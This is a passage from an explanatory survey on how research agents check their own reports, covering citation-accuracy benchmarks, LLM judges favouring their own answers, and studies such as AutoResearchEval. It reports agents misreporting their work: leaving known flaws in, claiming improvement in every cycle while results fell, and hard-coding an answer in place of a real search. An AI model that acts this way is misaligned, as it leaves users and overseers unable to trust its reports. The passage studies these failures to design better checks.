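More research also made the reports longer and denser. When Zhu and colleagues raised the limit from three gathering sessions to ten, the average report grew from about 21,300 to 29,200 characters and from 18.5 to 37.1 references. Average readability rose from 51.43 to 51.93 at five sessions, then fell to 51.66 at ten, but with ten tasks, a drop that small could easily be noise. The insurance report's readability fell more clearly, from 59.32 to 55.49 and then 54.79, as the report gained technical terms and citations.

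Zhu and colleagues then had the agent rephrase the ten-session reports, with less jargon and more explanation but the same arguments. Readability recovered to 51.92 and the other RACE scores barely changed. They didn't report citation accuracy for the rephrased versions, so we don't know whether the claims still matched their sources.

The judge in DeepConsult, the set of business questions, penalized dense writing much more heavily. On a sample of 20 questions, FS-Researcher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat OpenAI's agent on comprehensiveness every time, but on writing quality it won only 20 percent of the comparisons and lost 38 percent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the writing result mainly to its many technical terms and citations. Yet the agent presumably passed its own writing on the section checklist item about clear language without jargon, perhaps because it had just read dozens of pages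 that used the same terms.

### Repairing the form without losing content

An agent asked to change only a report's format can also damage its content. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five research agents for changes such as adding bullet points or a short summary. The agents made the requested change 86 to 99 percent of the time, but the revised reports scored lower on 14 to 28 percent of the content criteria that the drafts had at least partly met.

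The share of cited claims that were supported by their sources also fell, by 30 to 36 percentage points in Perplexity's agent, depending on the set of questions, and by 9 to 20 points in OpenAI's. It changed little in DR Tulu, an open-source agent. Some of the apparent losses may be noise in the judging, and several of the agents ran on small models that are now old. Chen and colleagues also tried giving the work to a separate editing agent, but when the request was about format, this reduced the content losses only slightly.

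A script should make any formatting changes it can, such as renumbering the references or moving the list to the end. The agent should make any other changes to structure or format before the final citation check, or repeat that check afterwards.

### High pass rates with poor sources

FINDER, published in December 2025, shows that a high pass rate can be a poor indicator of good sourcing. Its 100 tasks come with 419 checklist items, three to five per task. Experts drafted the items, and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped remove unclear ones. An outside judge applies them, so the results don't depend on the agents' self-assessments. The judge agreed well with human experts on two agents (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 and 0.87).

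| System | Items passed (%) | RACE score | Citation accuracy (%) | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroFlow, English tasks | 72.19 | 42.20 | 22.73 | 2.00 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 67.54 | 30.06 | 18.18 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 63.01 | 50.95 | 57.09 | 48.38 |
| o3 Deep Research | 57.52 | 46.25 | 65.98 | 76.58 |
| MiroFlow, Chinese tasks | 54.80 | 41.28 | 16.67 | 2.47 |

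MiroFlow had the highest pass rate on the checklist, but fewer than a quarter of its citations were accurate. Tongyi-DeepResearch had the second-highest pass rate and the lowest RACE score of all the systems. o3 Deep Research had the most accurate citations but passed fewer checklist items than either. Pass rate and citation accuracy were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of about 0.16 across the ten rows of the full results that include citation accuracy.

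MiroFlow leads only on the English tasks. Averaged over both languages, its pass rate is about 63.5 percent, almost the same as Gemini's. The low citation accuracy may partly reflect missing citations rather than false ones, since uncited reports score zero, but readers have very little to check in either case. Chen and colleagues note that Tongyi's agent was not trained to cite at all.

The items explain much of the gap. Of the 15 items in the OPPO team's three printed sample tasks, only one is about sources, and only two are mainly about style or length. The rest require particular content. For example, one requires the paper on misinformation to propose practical interventions for people with a high need for closure. A model can write plausible interventions from memory, and a judge can confirm that they are there without opening a source. Items purely about form are even easier to pass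 without evidence.

A script that counts sections and links can pass a report that relies on weak sources. It would have passed o3 Deep Research's review of contactless sensing, which covered the radio, optical and acoustic methods and provided numerous references. But for Apple's Face ID, the review repeatedly cited a third-party news site instead of Apple's own security paper.

In a more extreme case, *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, and told them to write a research paper supporting each one. The agents' average scores for structural completeness were between 92 and 100 out of 100, so a complete set of sections, figures and references is no evidence that a paper's conclusion is true. Because the agents were following instructions, the result doesn't show how often they would defend such claims unprompted.

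### How good form affects the reader

Good structure and formatting may also make readers less careful. The best evidence comes from *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), in which Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

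Users don't check most references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that even with ChatGPT, the system whose references were checked most, users hovered over only about 22 percent of references and clicked on about 12 percent. User satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references.

Both studies used chatbots rather than long reports, and neither tested headings, tables or a tidy outline. These features plausibly make a report look more reliable too, but that is conjecture.

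An agent's note at the top of a report saying that it passed every structural check might also make readers less alert to errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked data that an AI system had extracted from documents were less likely to spot errors when they had a language model's explanation. The study didn't test notes about structural checks.

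## Whether an agent can be trusted to grade its own work

A note that a report passed its self-check helps the reader only if the agent did the check, acted on the results, judged its own work fairly, and had the evidence it needed. Any of these conditions can fail separately, and each failure needs a different fix. For example, reminding an agent to review its work won't make its judgment fairer, and making its judgment fairer won't help it assess a source it has never opened.

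### Reviews that change nothing

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026) draws on AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 runs in which agents had to review their own work. For each task, the agent received a scientific question from a published paper, without the paper's method or findings. It had to propose a hypothesis, read the literature, run an experiment in code, analyse the results, write a report and then review that report. Eight combinations of model and software attempted 100 tasks each, and the runs averaged about 92 steps.

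A separate agent running on Claude Opus 5 then examined the code, data, logs and report of every run. It matched the problems it found to 45 failure patterns, which human experts had identified by studying runs. Six of the patterns concern the final review.

| What went wrong in the review | Runs | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a severe flaw and delivered the work without fixing it | 660 | 82.5 |
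| The agent missed a fatal flaw | 502 | 62.8 |
| The agent went through the review without examining the work critically | 319 | 39.9 |
| The agent never took the position of a hostile reviewer | 306 | 38.2 |
| The agent reported a flaw that didn't exist | 3 | 0.4 |
| The agent exploited an automated score or relied on it too much | 1 | 0.1 |

A run can show several of these patterns. The first is the most common of all 45.

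The third pattern is agents skipping the review altogether. In the run with the "to be filled in" fields, GLM-5.2 was supposed to name the weakest point of its work and what would change its mind, but it put placeholders in both fields and never replaced them. The rest of the run was respectable, and the agent even reported that one of its claims had not held up. A program could have caught the omission by rejecting placeholder text.

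Ignoring the result of a review is much harder to excuse. In one run, the agent had to test whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model was 22.4 percent better. But in its own review, the agent noted that the neural network had barely learned anything, which made the headline finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken about one line of code. The agent did neither and left the 22.4 percent figure at the top of the abstract.

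Strong models do this too. Claude Opus 4.8 called a chemistry result "robust" after its review had found that the control could only come out at zero and that one repeat had the opposite sign.

In one run, a MiniMax M3 agent calculated a study's statistical power with a formula that counted a factor of six twice. In its review, the agent missed the error and praised the calculation as the paper's strongest contribution.

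*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* suggests that agents ignored their reviews because a review is only more text from the same model in the same run, and nothing forces the agent to change the report in response. The software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, although the study didn't test this. FS-Researcher already does something similar by returning a task to "in progress" when an item fails. However, an agent that can't finish while a flaw is unresolved might start describing its flaws more mildly, much as the agent in the published coverage log relaxed its standard in the third session.

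The percentages may be too high. An automatic filter rejected any analysis that listed fewer than three problems with the review, so even a run with a flawless review was likely to be recorded as having problems. The average run shows 2.2 of the patterns in the table, or 3.0 including those the judge raised with reservations, which is suspiciously close to the required three. The judge was also warned specifically about agents that name a defect and then leave it in. The judge agreed well with human experts overall, but the study treats patterns that depend on judging an agent's reasoning, including the first four in the table, as less certain.

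The last two rows are more encouraging. When these agents criticized their own work, they were almost always right, though they missed many faults (high precision but poor recall). A developer can therefore take a fault that the agent reports seriously, but should be much more sceptical when it reports none.

### The first signs of favouritism

An agent may miss faults in its own work because it favours that work. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested language models as judges of chatbot answers. The verdicts depended partly on the order and length of the answers, and the models also seemed to prefer their own answers. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues had models compare news summaries. Models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, which suggested that models favour their own writing because they recognize it.

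The trouble with such tests is that a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Comparing the model's marks with those of human graders doesn't fully solve this, because a judge that is generous to everyone will also seem generous to itself. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tried to separate the three effects. In simplified form, they assume that

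$$\text{judge's score} = a + b \times \text{human score} + c \times \text{own}$$

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The number *a* captures general generosity, *b* captures how closely the judge follows human opinion, and *c* is the favouritism. Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.25. If humans give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other one 0.40.

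Nine models each answered 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers. Three trained people and all nine models then graded the answers on six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models from the same company. Two older Claude models showed almost no favouritism, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) likewise found a systematic bias, measured against human ratings, when models graded their own summaries.

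*Play Favorites* may overestimate favouritism by the best models. Its human scores are noisy. Agreement between graders averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, although that measure is known to be low when most of the marks are the same. If a strong model's answers are better in ways that the human scores partly miss, the paper's formula will count some of that quality as favouritism.

The judges were also generous to everyone, with average marks mostly between 0.90 and the maximum of 1.0. In a self-check, this leniency is as harmful as favouritism, because an agent that gives nearly everything 0.95 will rarely fail an item.

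### Favouritism or poor judgement

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies greatly overstated how much LLM judges favour their own answers. Those studies mostly counted how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was the worse of the two. But a model that got a question wrong may just be bad at judging answers to that question, in which case it would often vote for the worse answer no matter who wrote it.

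Their control replaces the judge's own bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question:

$$\text{favouritism} = P(\text{vote for own worse answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's worse answer})$$

Suppose a model gets a maths problem wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it picks its own answer 50 percent of the time, but also picks another model's wrong answer 45 percent of the time, favouritism towards its own work can account for only the five-point difference.

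The team repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons from mathematics, programming, translation, summarization and other tasks. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 percent of the apparent favouritism, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

In the summarization test from 2024, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own worse summaries about half the time, but voted for other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 points more often. This may be because the other models' summaries were better. The control ensures only that both summaries lose to the same rival, so one may lose narrowly and the other badly. Such differences in quality could also have hidden some real favouritism elsewhere. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge the problem, particularly for tasks without a definite right answer. They got similar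 but noisier results when they matched replacements more closely, for example by using only those with the same wrong answer.

This is only partly good news for self-checks, because the judges still voted for their own worse answers between 15 and 68 percent of the time, depending on the model and the task. If the cause is mostly poor judgement, another model of similar ability will make many of the same mistakes. The agent will also be least reliable when checking the claims it got wrong, because it will probably misunderstand the same things again. For example, an agent that thinks a solvency ratio measures profit will write a wrong sentence about AXA and then approve it.

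Making the judge reason step by step before voting reduced favouritism in some cases, but several Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned first. An instruction to think carefully about each checklist item is therefore a weak safeguard against favouritism.

### Stronger models

Roytburg and colleagues' results for six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model suggest that favouritism increases with model size. The table shows their results on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow everyday instructions.

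| Model size (billion parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer (%) | Left after the control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest model votes almost at random, so its bad votes are unrelated to who wrote the answer. The largest is a better judge and makes fewer than half as many bad votes, but favouritism towards its own answers seems to explain more than half of the ones it does make.

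A study by Jinming Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they tested 20 models and found that greater ability didn't reduce favouritism and could make it worse.

The models in these controlled studies are now old, but the research group Epoch AI has tested recent ones on tasks from its own work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met those standards. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

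This resembles the situation of a research agent, which has to decide whether a long and imperfect piece of work is good enough. The result doesn't prove favouritism, though. A model might also rate another model's output above the human work, perhaps because it gives more weight to thoroughness and polish than Epoch's staff do. The control by Roytburg and colleagues would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, a model that rates its own draft above a better one may stop improving it too soon.

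### When the agent also writes the questions

In some of the systems with task-specific checklists, the agent both writes and applies the criteria. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations.

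Each model ranked itself first. The table gives the average rank of each model's translations, where 1 is best. For the last column, the model wrote the texts but an independent program graded the translations.

| Model | Rank from itself | Average rank from the other two | Difference | Difference with independent grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.48 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.22 | 1.52 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
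| Claude Opus 4 | 1.12 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Each model gained some advantage from writing the test and more from also grading it. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage came from writing the test, while most of Claude Opus 4's came from grading.

The differences somewhat exaggerate how much each model favours itself, because the other two models also put themselves first and so rank it lower. Xu and colleagues chose languages in which the models still differ in quality, because all three translate widely used languages so well that favouritism is hard to measure.

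Each model may have scored better on the tests it wrote because it tends to repeat its own phrases and patterns, particularly in languages it knows poorly, and translates such text more easily. The models also wrote easier texts when they had to supply a reference translation too. On Gemini's Bemba texts, this requirement lowered the translation error score from 8.49 to 2.73. A research agent could similarly write easier criteria if it already has a possible answer. For example, an agent that has found three years of Ping An's dividends may accept "recent dividends" as a sufficient criterion. Deriving the criteria from the request before the first search makes it harder to fit them to an answer.

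### An agent that always reports progress

Even a fair and competent judge will make mistakes if it lacks the information needed to decide. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this in a small pilot. They had an agent edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. After each change, a simulation of visitors counted the sign-ups, but the agent had no access to the simulation. The count depended on four properties of the site: whether it had a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the text.

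The agent made one change per cycle, for six cycles, and there were three ways of deciding whether to keep it:

- The first way relied on the agent's own report and accepted a change whenever the agent had edited something and given a reason.
- The second used a stronger model as a judge. It read the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can drive visitors away.
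- The third accepted a change only if the number of simulated sign-ups had risen.

With three repetitions of each, there were 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every one, but sign-ups rose in only 24. In the other 30, or 56 percent, they stayed the same or fell. We can write the value of the agent's claim as

$$P(\text{improved} \mid \text{claimed}) = \frac{24}{54} \approx 0.44 = P(\text{improved})$$

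Someone who heard the claim knew no more than someone who hadn't, because the agent would have said the same thing either way.

| Who decided | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes without a gain (%) | Highest average sign-ups | Final average sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 18 | 56 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger judge | 9 | 44 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulated sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

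The zero in the last row is true by definition, since this method accepts only gains.

One run that relied on the agent's own report shows how the losses came about. The agent first cut two steps from the sign-up process, rewrote the landing page around a clear button and removed a verification step. Sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added praise from customers, an email field and a testimonial, all standard advice, and sign-ups fell to 91, but the agent reported each of the six changes as an improvement.

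The stronger judge was more critical but not much more accurate. It accepted four of the ten changes that brought no gain and rejected three of the eight that brought one. Picking nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least this well about 32 percent of the time. The judge's reasons were sensible. It once approved a new headline section as a clean improvement, but the page became heavier and sign-ups dropped by 23. The judge could not have learned from the files how strongly these simulated visitors would react to a heavy page.

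### When success is visible

In a second task, success was visible in the website itself, which needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes, accepting every change that met another requirement and rejecting edits that only polished the wording. Park and Choi conclude that the judge's earlier errors came from missing information rather than lack of ability.

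When changes were accepted on the agent's own report, half of those on the second task still brought no gain. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent can check its own work when the answer is in front of it, because nobody had the agent compare the site with each of the five requirements. Any edit was accepted if it came with a reason. A self-verification checklist requires more than that, so these results apply to unsupported claims of success and can't show how well the agent would have done with a checklist.

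The contrast between the two tasks is the most useful part of the experiment for research agents. Checking whether the insurance report has a section on dividends is like the second task, while checking whether Allianz will lead in total assets is like the first, since the answer isn't in the workspace and may not exist yet. Many checklist items can be either, depending on what the agent opens. An agent that opens only its own report can judge only whether a claim about Manulife sounds right, unless it also opens the saved annual report to see whether the passage supports the claim.

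Park and Choi also tested how much detail the feedback needs. When the agent learned only whether each change had passed, without the number of sign-ups, the final average was 110.0 instead of 113.0. With three repetitions, that difference means very little. If the result holds up, a developer doesn't need an elaborate critique for every item. A plain pass or fail may provide most of the benefit if it comes from a check that has access to the evidence.

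### Limits of the pilot

This is a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and three repetitions per condition, so the exact percentages mean little. Park and Choi also designed the simulated visitors and chose how strongly each property affects them. Different choices could have made the agent's changes look better or worse. They defend the general pattern by noting that many changes experts expect to help a real website don't.

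Park and Choi also changed their main measure. Their original plan counted an accepted change as false progress only if sign-ups stayed exactly the same. By that definition, no condition had any false progress, because every accepted change that failed to increase sign-ups had reduced them. Counting the losses is clearly more sensible, but Park and Choi had not formally frozen their plan before the experiment, so they describe it as exploratory.

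Outside checks are limited by what they measure, and the simulated sign-ups were an imperfect measure. Removing the verification step counted as an improvement, even though the judge reasonably objected that it would let in unverified accounts. A checklist that counted opened sources would have the same weakness, because an agent can raise the count by opening irrelevant pages.

Park and Choi began this work after watching an agent run a real web service for about six weeks. The agent judged each of its own cycles by whether it had produced a new analysis, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. A single case can't establish the cause, but it makes the pilot's result easier to believe. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a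 training method as good as a recent human one. The best agent achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains.

### Where self-checking has helped

In 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion had a model criticize its own output and try again, on the assumption that it could judge its own work. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that without outside feedback, self-correction did not improve performance on reasoning problems and sometimes made it worse. The same year, Pan and colleagues found that a model gave its essays higher scores from one revision to the next while the essays stopped improving or got worse.

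Unlike those early systems, research agents can look things up, and the more successful checks make use of this. When Rao and colleagues let models test their own links, far fewer links failed, because the models could act on a web server's response instead of guessing whether an address worked. When Sabharwal and colleagues told agents to revise their reports without such information, the agents lost nearly as much as they gained.

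A good list of questions seems to help a checker even when it already has access to evidence. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, a checker with web access caught far more wrong answers than a judge without it. A checker that also had narrow questions based on the agent's typical errors caught even more, although the checkers differed in other ways too.

This supports rubric-guided self-checks, with two reservations. The agents in AutoResearchEval caught plenty of errors but left them in, so catching errors doesn't necessarily improve the report. The systems with the clearest improvements, such as RhinoInsight, also changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the self-checks contributed.

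Evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Park and Choi describe two studies of software agents with different results. In one, by Gabor and colleagues, a judge that read the agent's work was very good at detecting cheating on programming tasks, and hidden tests added little. In the other, by Advani, agents claimed success on tasks they had failed. None of the combinations of five judges and five prompts reliably detected this, although a program could verify the outcomes. Cheating may be easier to spot because it leaves a visible trick in the code, whereas a false claim of success may leave only a missing step.

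Agents sometimes fail to check their reports against evidence they already have. In one AutoResearchEval run, GPT-5-mini reported that removing half the connections from a neural network would cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules, but the agent's results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the removal. Similar mismatches between the report and the code appeared in 60.5 percent of the runs. The agent could have found them with its existing abilities if it had been told to compare two files. These mismatches were about as common in strong models as in weak ones, whereas invented sources and results were much rarer in the strongest.

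### Finding the cause in a particular agent

If an agent's self-check misses faults, a developer can find out why by running a few tests on reports with known faults. The developer can plant these faults, for example by changing a year or removing a source.

The first test is to compare the faults in the agent's log with the finished report. If the agent logged that AXA's ratio came from a search snippet and the ratio still appears without a warning, the check worked but the software failed to enforce it. Blocking delivery until the entry is resolved is likely to fix that more reliably than changing the model or the wording.

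To test whether an agent misses faults because it favours its own work, the developer can adapt the control from Roytburg and colleagues. The agent applies the same checklist to its own reports and to another model's reports on the same tasks, with the same faults planted in both. If it finds 60 percent of the faults in the other model's reports and 30 percent in its own, it is probably favouring its own work. If it finds about 40 percent in both, favouritism isn't the main problem. The agent should do both checks in a new session, so that its context doesn't include a record of writing its own reports.

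In the third test, the agent checks the same claims again with the relevant passages beside them. If it now finds most of the faults, the checklist should require it to open the sources every time. If it still misses them, more evidence won't help, because the model can't judge that kind of claim.

In these tests, a developer needs about 40 faults in each group to reliably detect a 30-point difference between two detection rates near 50 percent, and about 390 in each group to detect a 10-point difference. The favouritism that Roytburg and colleagues measured was usually below 10 points after the control, so a developer with only a few dozen faults will probably learn more from the first and third tests than from the second.

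## Choosing who or what does the checking

If an agent keeps missing a kind of fault in its own work, the developer can give that checklist item to a different checker. The best choice is usually the cheapest checker that can determine whether the work passes. A script can count the words in a report or match its links to the trace for almost nothing, and it gets the same result every time. A model or a person would cost more and make more mistakes.

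Some checklist items are too broad for any cheap checker, but a developer can often split them. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu et al., 2026) summarizes a rule from earlier work on delegation: if nobody can reliably verify the result of a task, the task should be divided until somebody can verify each part. The checklist item "Is the section on dividends good?" can be divided into three questions in the same way. A script can check whether the section has five years of figures for each insurer, a model with the annual reports can check whether the figures match them, and someone who knows insurance can judge whether the figures matter.

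### What each checker can and can't do

| Checker | What it has to work with | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | The files, the trace and the responses of web servers | Almost nothing once someone has written it | Anything that depends on meaning |
| Same model in a new session | The request, the report and the checklist | One more reading of the report | Errors that come from its own misunderstandings |
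| Different model | The same material | About the same, plus a second model to maintain | Errors that both models make, and anything the report hides |
| Model that can open the files and sources | The workspace, the trace and the web | From minutes to over an hour, and many more tokens | Sources that nobody found, and weak ideas |
| Person | All of the above and knowledge of the field | Hours of skilled work | Whatever there is no time to read |

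Checking in a new session helps because the agent no longer has its plans and drafts in its context. When it can see them, it can easily read a sentence as saying what it meant to write. A new session can't correct a misunderstanding that the model brings to every session. Nobody appears to have measured how much a new session alone improves a research agent's self-check.

Using a different model as the reviewer removes most of the concern about self-preference, but that model may share the writer's misunderstanding, and it can pick up the writer's errors from the material it receives. According to Rasheed and colleagues, reviewer agents often work from the same evidence trail as the writer, so they confirm that the report matches the trail and overlook mistakes in it. If the writer's notes give the wrong year for AXA's ratio, a reviewer that reads only the notes will approve that year. The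 reviewer should therefore get the user's request and the saved pages, and should see the writer's notes only after reaching its own verdict.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), by the Chinese company StepFun, describes how a group of agents can check a text against sources. StepFun used the group to produce training examples, but a developer could use the same steps to check a report:

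1. One agent breaks the text into separate points, such as dates, places, figures and causes.
2. Another decides which points need checking and what kind of source could settle each.
3. A third searches for several sources and compares them with the point.
4. A fourth changes the plan as results come in, to avoid unnecessary searches.
5. The last gives each point a verdict of "support", "refute" or "doubtful", with citations.

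A judge model then receives each point with its verdict and evidence, and decides whether the verdict follows. This last step takes little compute because the judge reads only a few lines per point. The judge catches a verdict that contradicts its own evidence, but not one that rests on a badly chosen source.

### Reading the files instead of the transcript

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* compares two ways of finding failures in an agent's work. One judge, Claude Opus 5, received only the transcript of a run and answered in a single call. The other, used for the study's main results, was an agent that could open all the files from a run and execute code. Both judged which of the 45 failure patterns were present in each of 50 runs, and the study compared their answers with those of human experts.

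The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. The correction matters here because most patterns are absent from most runs, so even a careless judge that usually answers "absent" will often be right. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching decisions and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

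Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The transcript judge matched the experts on 84.6 percent of decisions, but the published figures imply that chance alone would produce about 67 percent agreement. The judge therefore gained 17.6 of the 33 percentage points possible above chance, which gives a kappa of 0.53.

| | Transcript only | All the files |
|---|---|---|
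| Decisions that matched the experts | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Recall | 63.5% | 80.7% |

For comparison, the experts reached a kappa of 0.85 with one another after five rounds of labelling and discussion. The judge that read the files came fairly close. The transcript judge missed more than a third of the failures the experts found.

The study concludes that a judge needs the files to detect failures that don't appear in the transcript. That is very plausible, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the files. The file-reading judge also had a fixed rubric for each stage of the work and nine rules against common misjudgements, and it had to cite a log line, file name or exact number for every fault. A separate program rejected superficial analyses and made the judge redo them. Any of these could have raised its score.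 The experts had also refined the list of patterns on the same 50 runs, so some of the judge's rules may fit those runs unusually well. Giving the transcript judge the same rubric and procedure would isolate the effect of the files.

There is other evidence that access to logs and code matters. Luo and colleagues, cited in Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), found that examining them exposes faults such as leaked test data and selective reporting far more effectively than examining the finished paper.

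Even a checker with all the files has to trace where an answer came from. In one AutoResearchEval run, the agent had to search for the best design for a quantum error-correcting code. Its program contained a genuine search but ran it only if someone turned on a setting, which the grader never did. By default, the program printed an answer stored in advance. A reviewer could have read the code and found a suitable method, then run it and got a plausible answer, without noticing the problem. It appears only when someone traces which part of the program produced the answer. A research report can have a similar fault if the agent took a figure from a blog even though the workspace contains the right annual report. To catch this, the checker has to follow the figure back to its source.

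### A reviewer that reruns the study

In Fujimura's system, described in October 2026, a research agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol chooses a question about society or the environment, analyses public data on a laptop and writes a paper. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from a different company, then reviews the draft.

The research agent has to keep records that a reviewer can check. It saves its plans before running the experiments they describe, lists the evidence for each claim, and supplies one command that regenerates every number, table and figure without calling an AI model. The reviewer works on a copy. It runs the command, checks that the plans came before the results, searches for earlier work and writes numbered findings. The research agent then has two hours to respond and revise the paper.

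Fujimura reports five consecutive runs in which the reviewer reproduced the reported numbers every time but asked for major revisions to four of the five papers. It listed 40 faults: one critical, 25 moderate and 14 minor.

The main faults were in the conclusions drawn from correct numbers. One paper tested whether embeddings (numerical summaries of satellite images) help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. As a planned control, the agent shuffled the embeddings so that they no longer matched their locations. The shuffled embeddings changed the result about as much as the real ones. The abstract still presented the improvement, although the agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying such a result. After the review, the agent wrote that the study had not established a benefit from the embeddings. Another abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned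 conditions that had given different results.

A script could have confirmed every number in those abstracts, but finding the faults required a reviewer that could compare the abstracts with the plans. A research agent that writes cited reports could allow the same comparison by saving its acceptance criteria before it searches. The reviewer of the insurance report could then see whether the agent had switched from future assets to "overall strength" after finding more material on the latter.

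The reviews took between 20 and 73 minutes, about 7 percent of the time the agents had spent on their drafts. Responding to them took another 42 to 75 minutes. The system also consulted a critic, GPT-6 Astra, before the main work began. The critic saw the agent's five best candidate questions without their scores and made one set of comments, which cost about two dollars per run. The comments never changed which question the agent chose, but each time they changed how the agent made its comparisons or measurements. In one run, the critic pointed out that the agent was about to test a map against data that would share the map's errors, advice that would have been much less useful after the paper was finished.

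The research agent accepted or partly accepted all 40 of the reviewer's findings. The findings may all have been correct, or the agent may accept any criticism. It was somewhat more selective with the critic, adopting at least part of 89 of its 119 points. Nobody reviewed the revised papers in the same way, and Fujimura didn't compare their quality before and after review, so the study doesn't show how much the reviewer improved them. Two other models that read only the final papers still gave them low marks for novelty and clarity.

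The records also contained errors. In three runs, after the software compacted the conversation, the research agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura therefore took the times from a separate agent that managed the runs. Such errors are another reason for the software, rather than the agent, to supply the trace.

### Measuring how hard a report is to check

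Any checker works faster if the report makes its evidence easy to find. Provenance coverage and provenance soundness are two of the four measures in Rasheed and colleagues' Auditable Autonomous Research standard.

| Measure | What it measures | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | The share of claims with a complete path back to their sources | A script, if the agent recorded the paths |
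| Provenance soundness | The share of citations whose source supports the claim | A model with the sources |
| Contradiction transparency | The share of conflicts in the evidence that the report discloses | A model with the sources, for the conflicts it can find |
| Audit effort | The average time an expert needs to verify a claim | A person with a stopwatch |

Contradiction transparency and audit effort have the formulas

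$$\text{CTran} = \frac{|D|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{AEff} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} T_c$$

where *K* is the set of conflicts between sources, *D* is the set of those conflicts that the report mentions, *C* is a representative sample of claims and *T* is the number of minutes an expert needs to verify claim *c*. Suppose the saved sources disagree about four of the insurers' figures and the report mentions one of the disagreements. Its contradiction transparency is 0.25. The airport report that ignored a conflicting spending figure would do badly on this measure, even if the page it cited did support its own figure.

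The hard part is finding all the conflicts. A checker that overlooks three of the four will give the same report a perfect score, and sources the agent never found don't count. The definition is also slightly unclear, because the formula counts sources that contradict each other, while the paper's worked example counts sources that contradict a claim in the report. A developer should probably record both kinds of contradiction, since either can mislead a reader.

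To avoid paying experts for every measurement, Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort from the number of steps and sources behind each claim. But a claim that rests on one 300-page annual report would appear easy to verify even if the agent didn't record the page and the auditor had to search for it.

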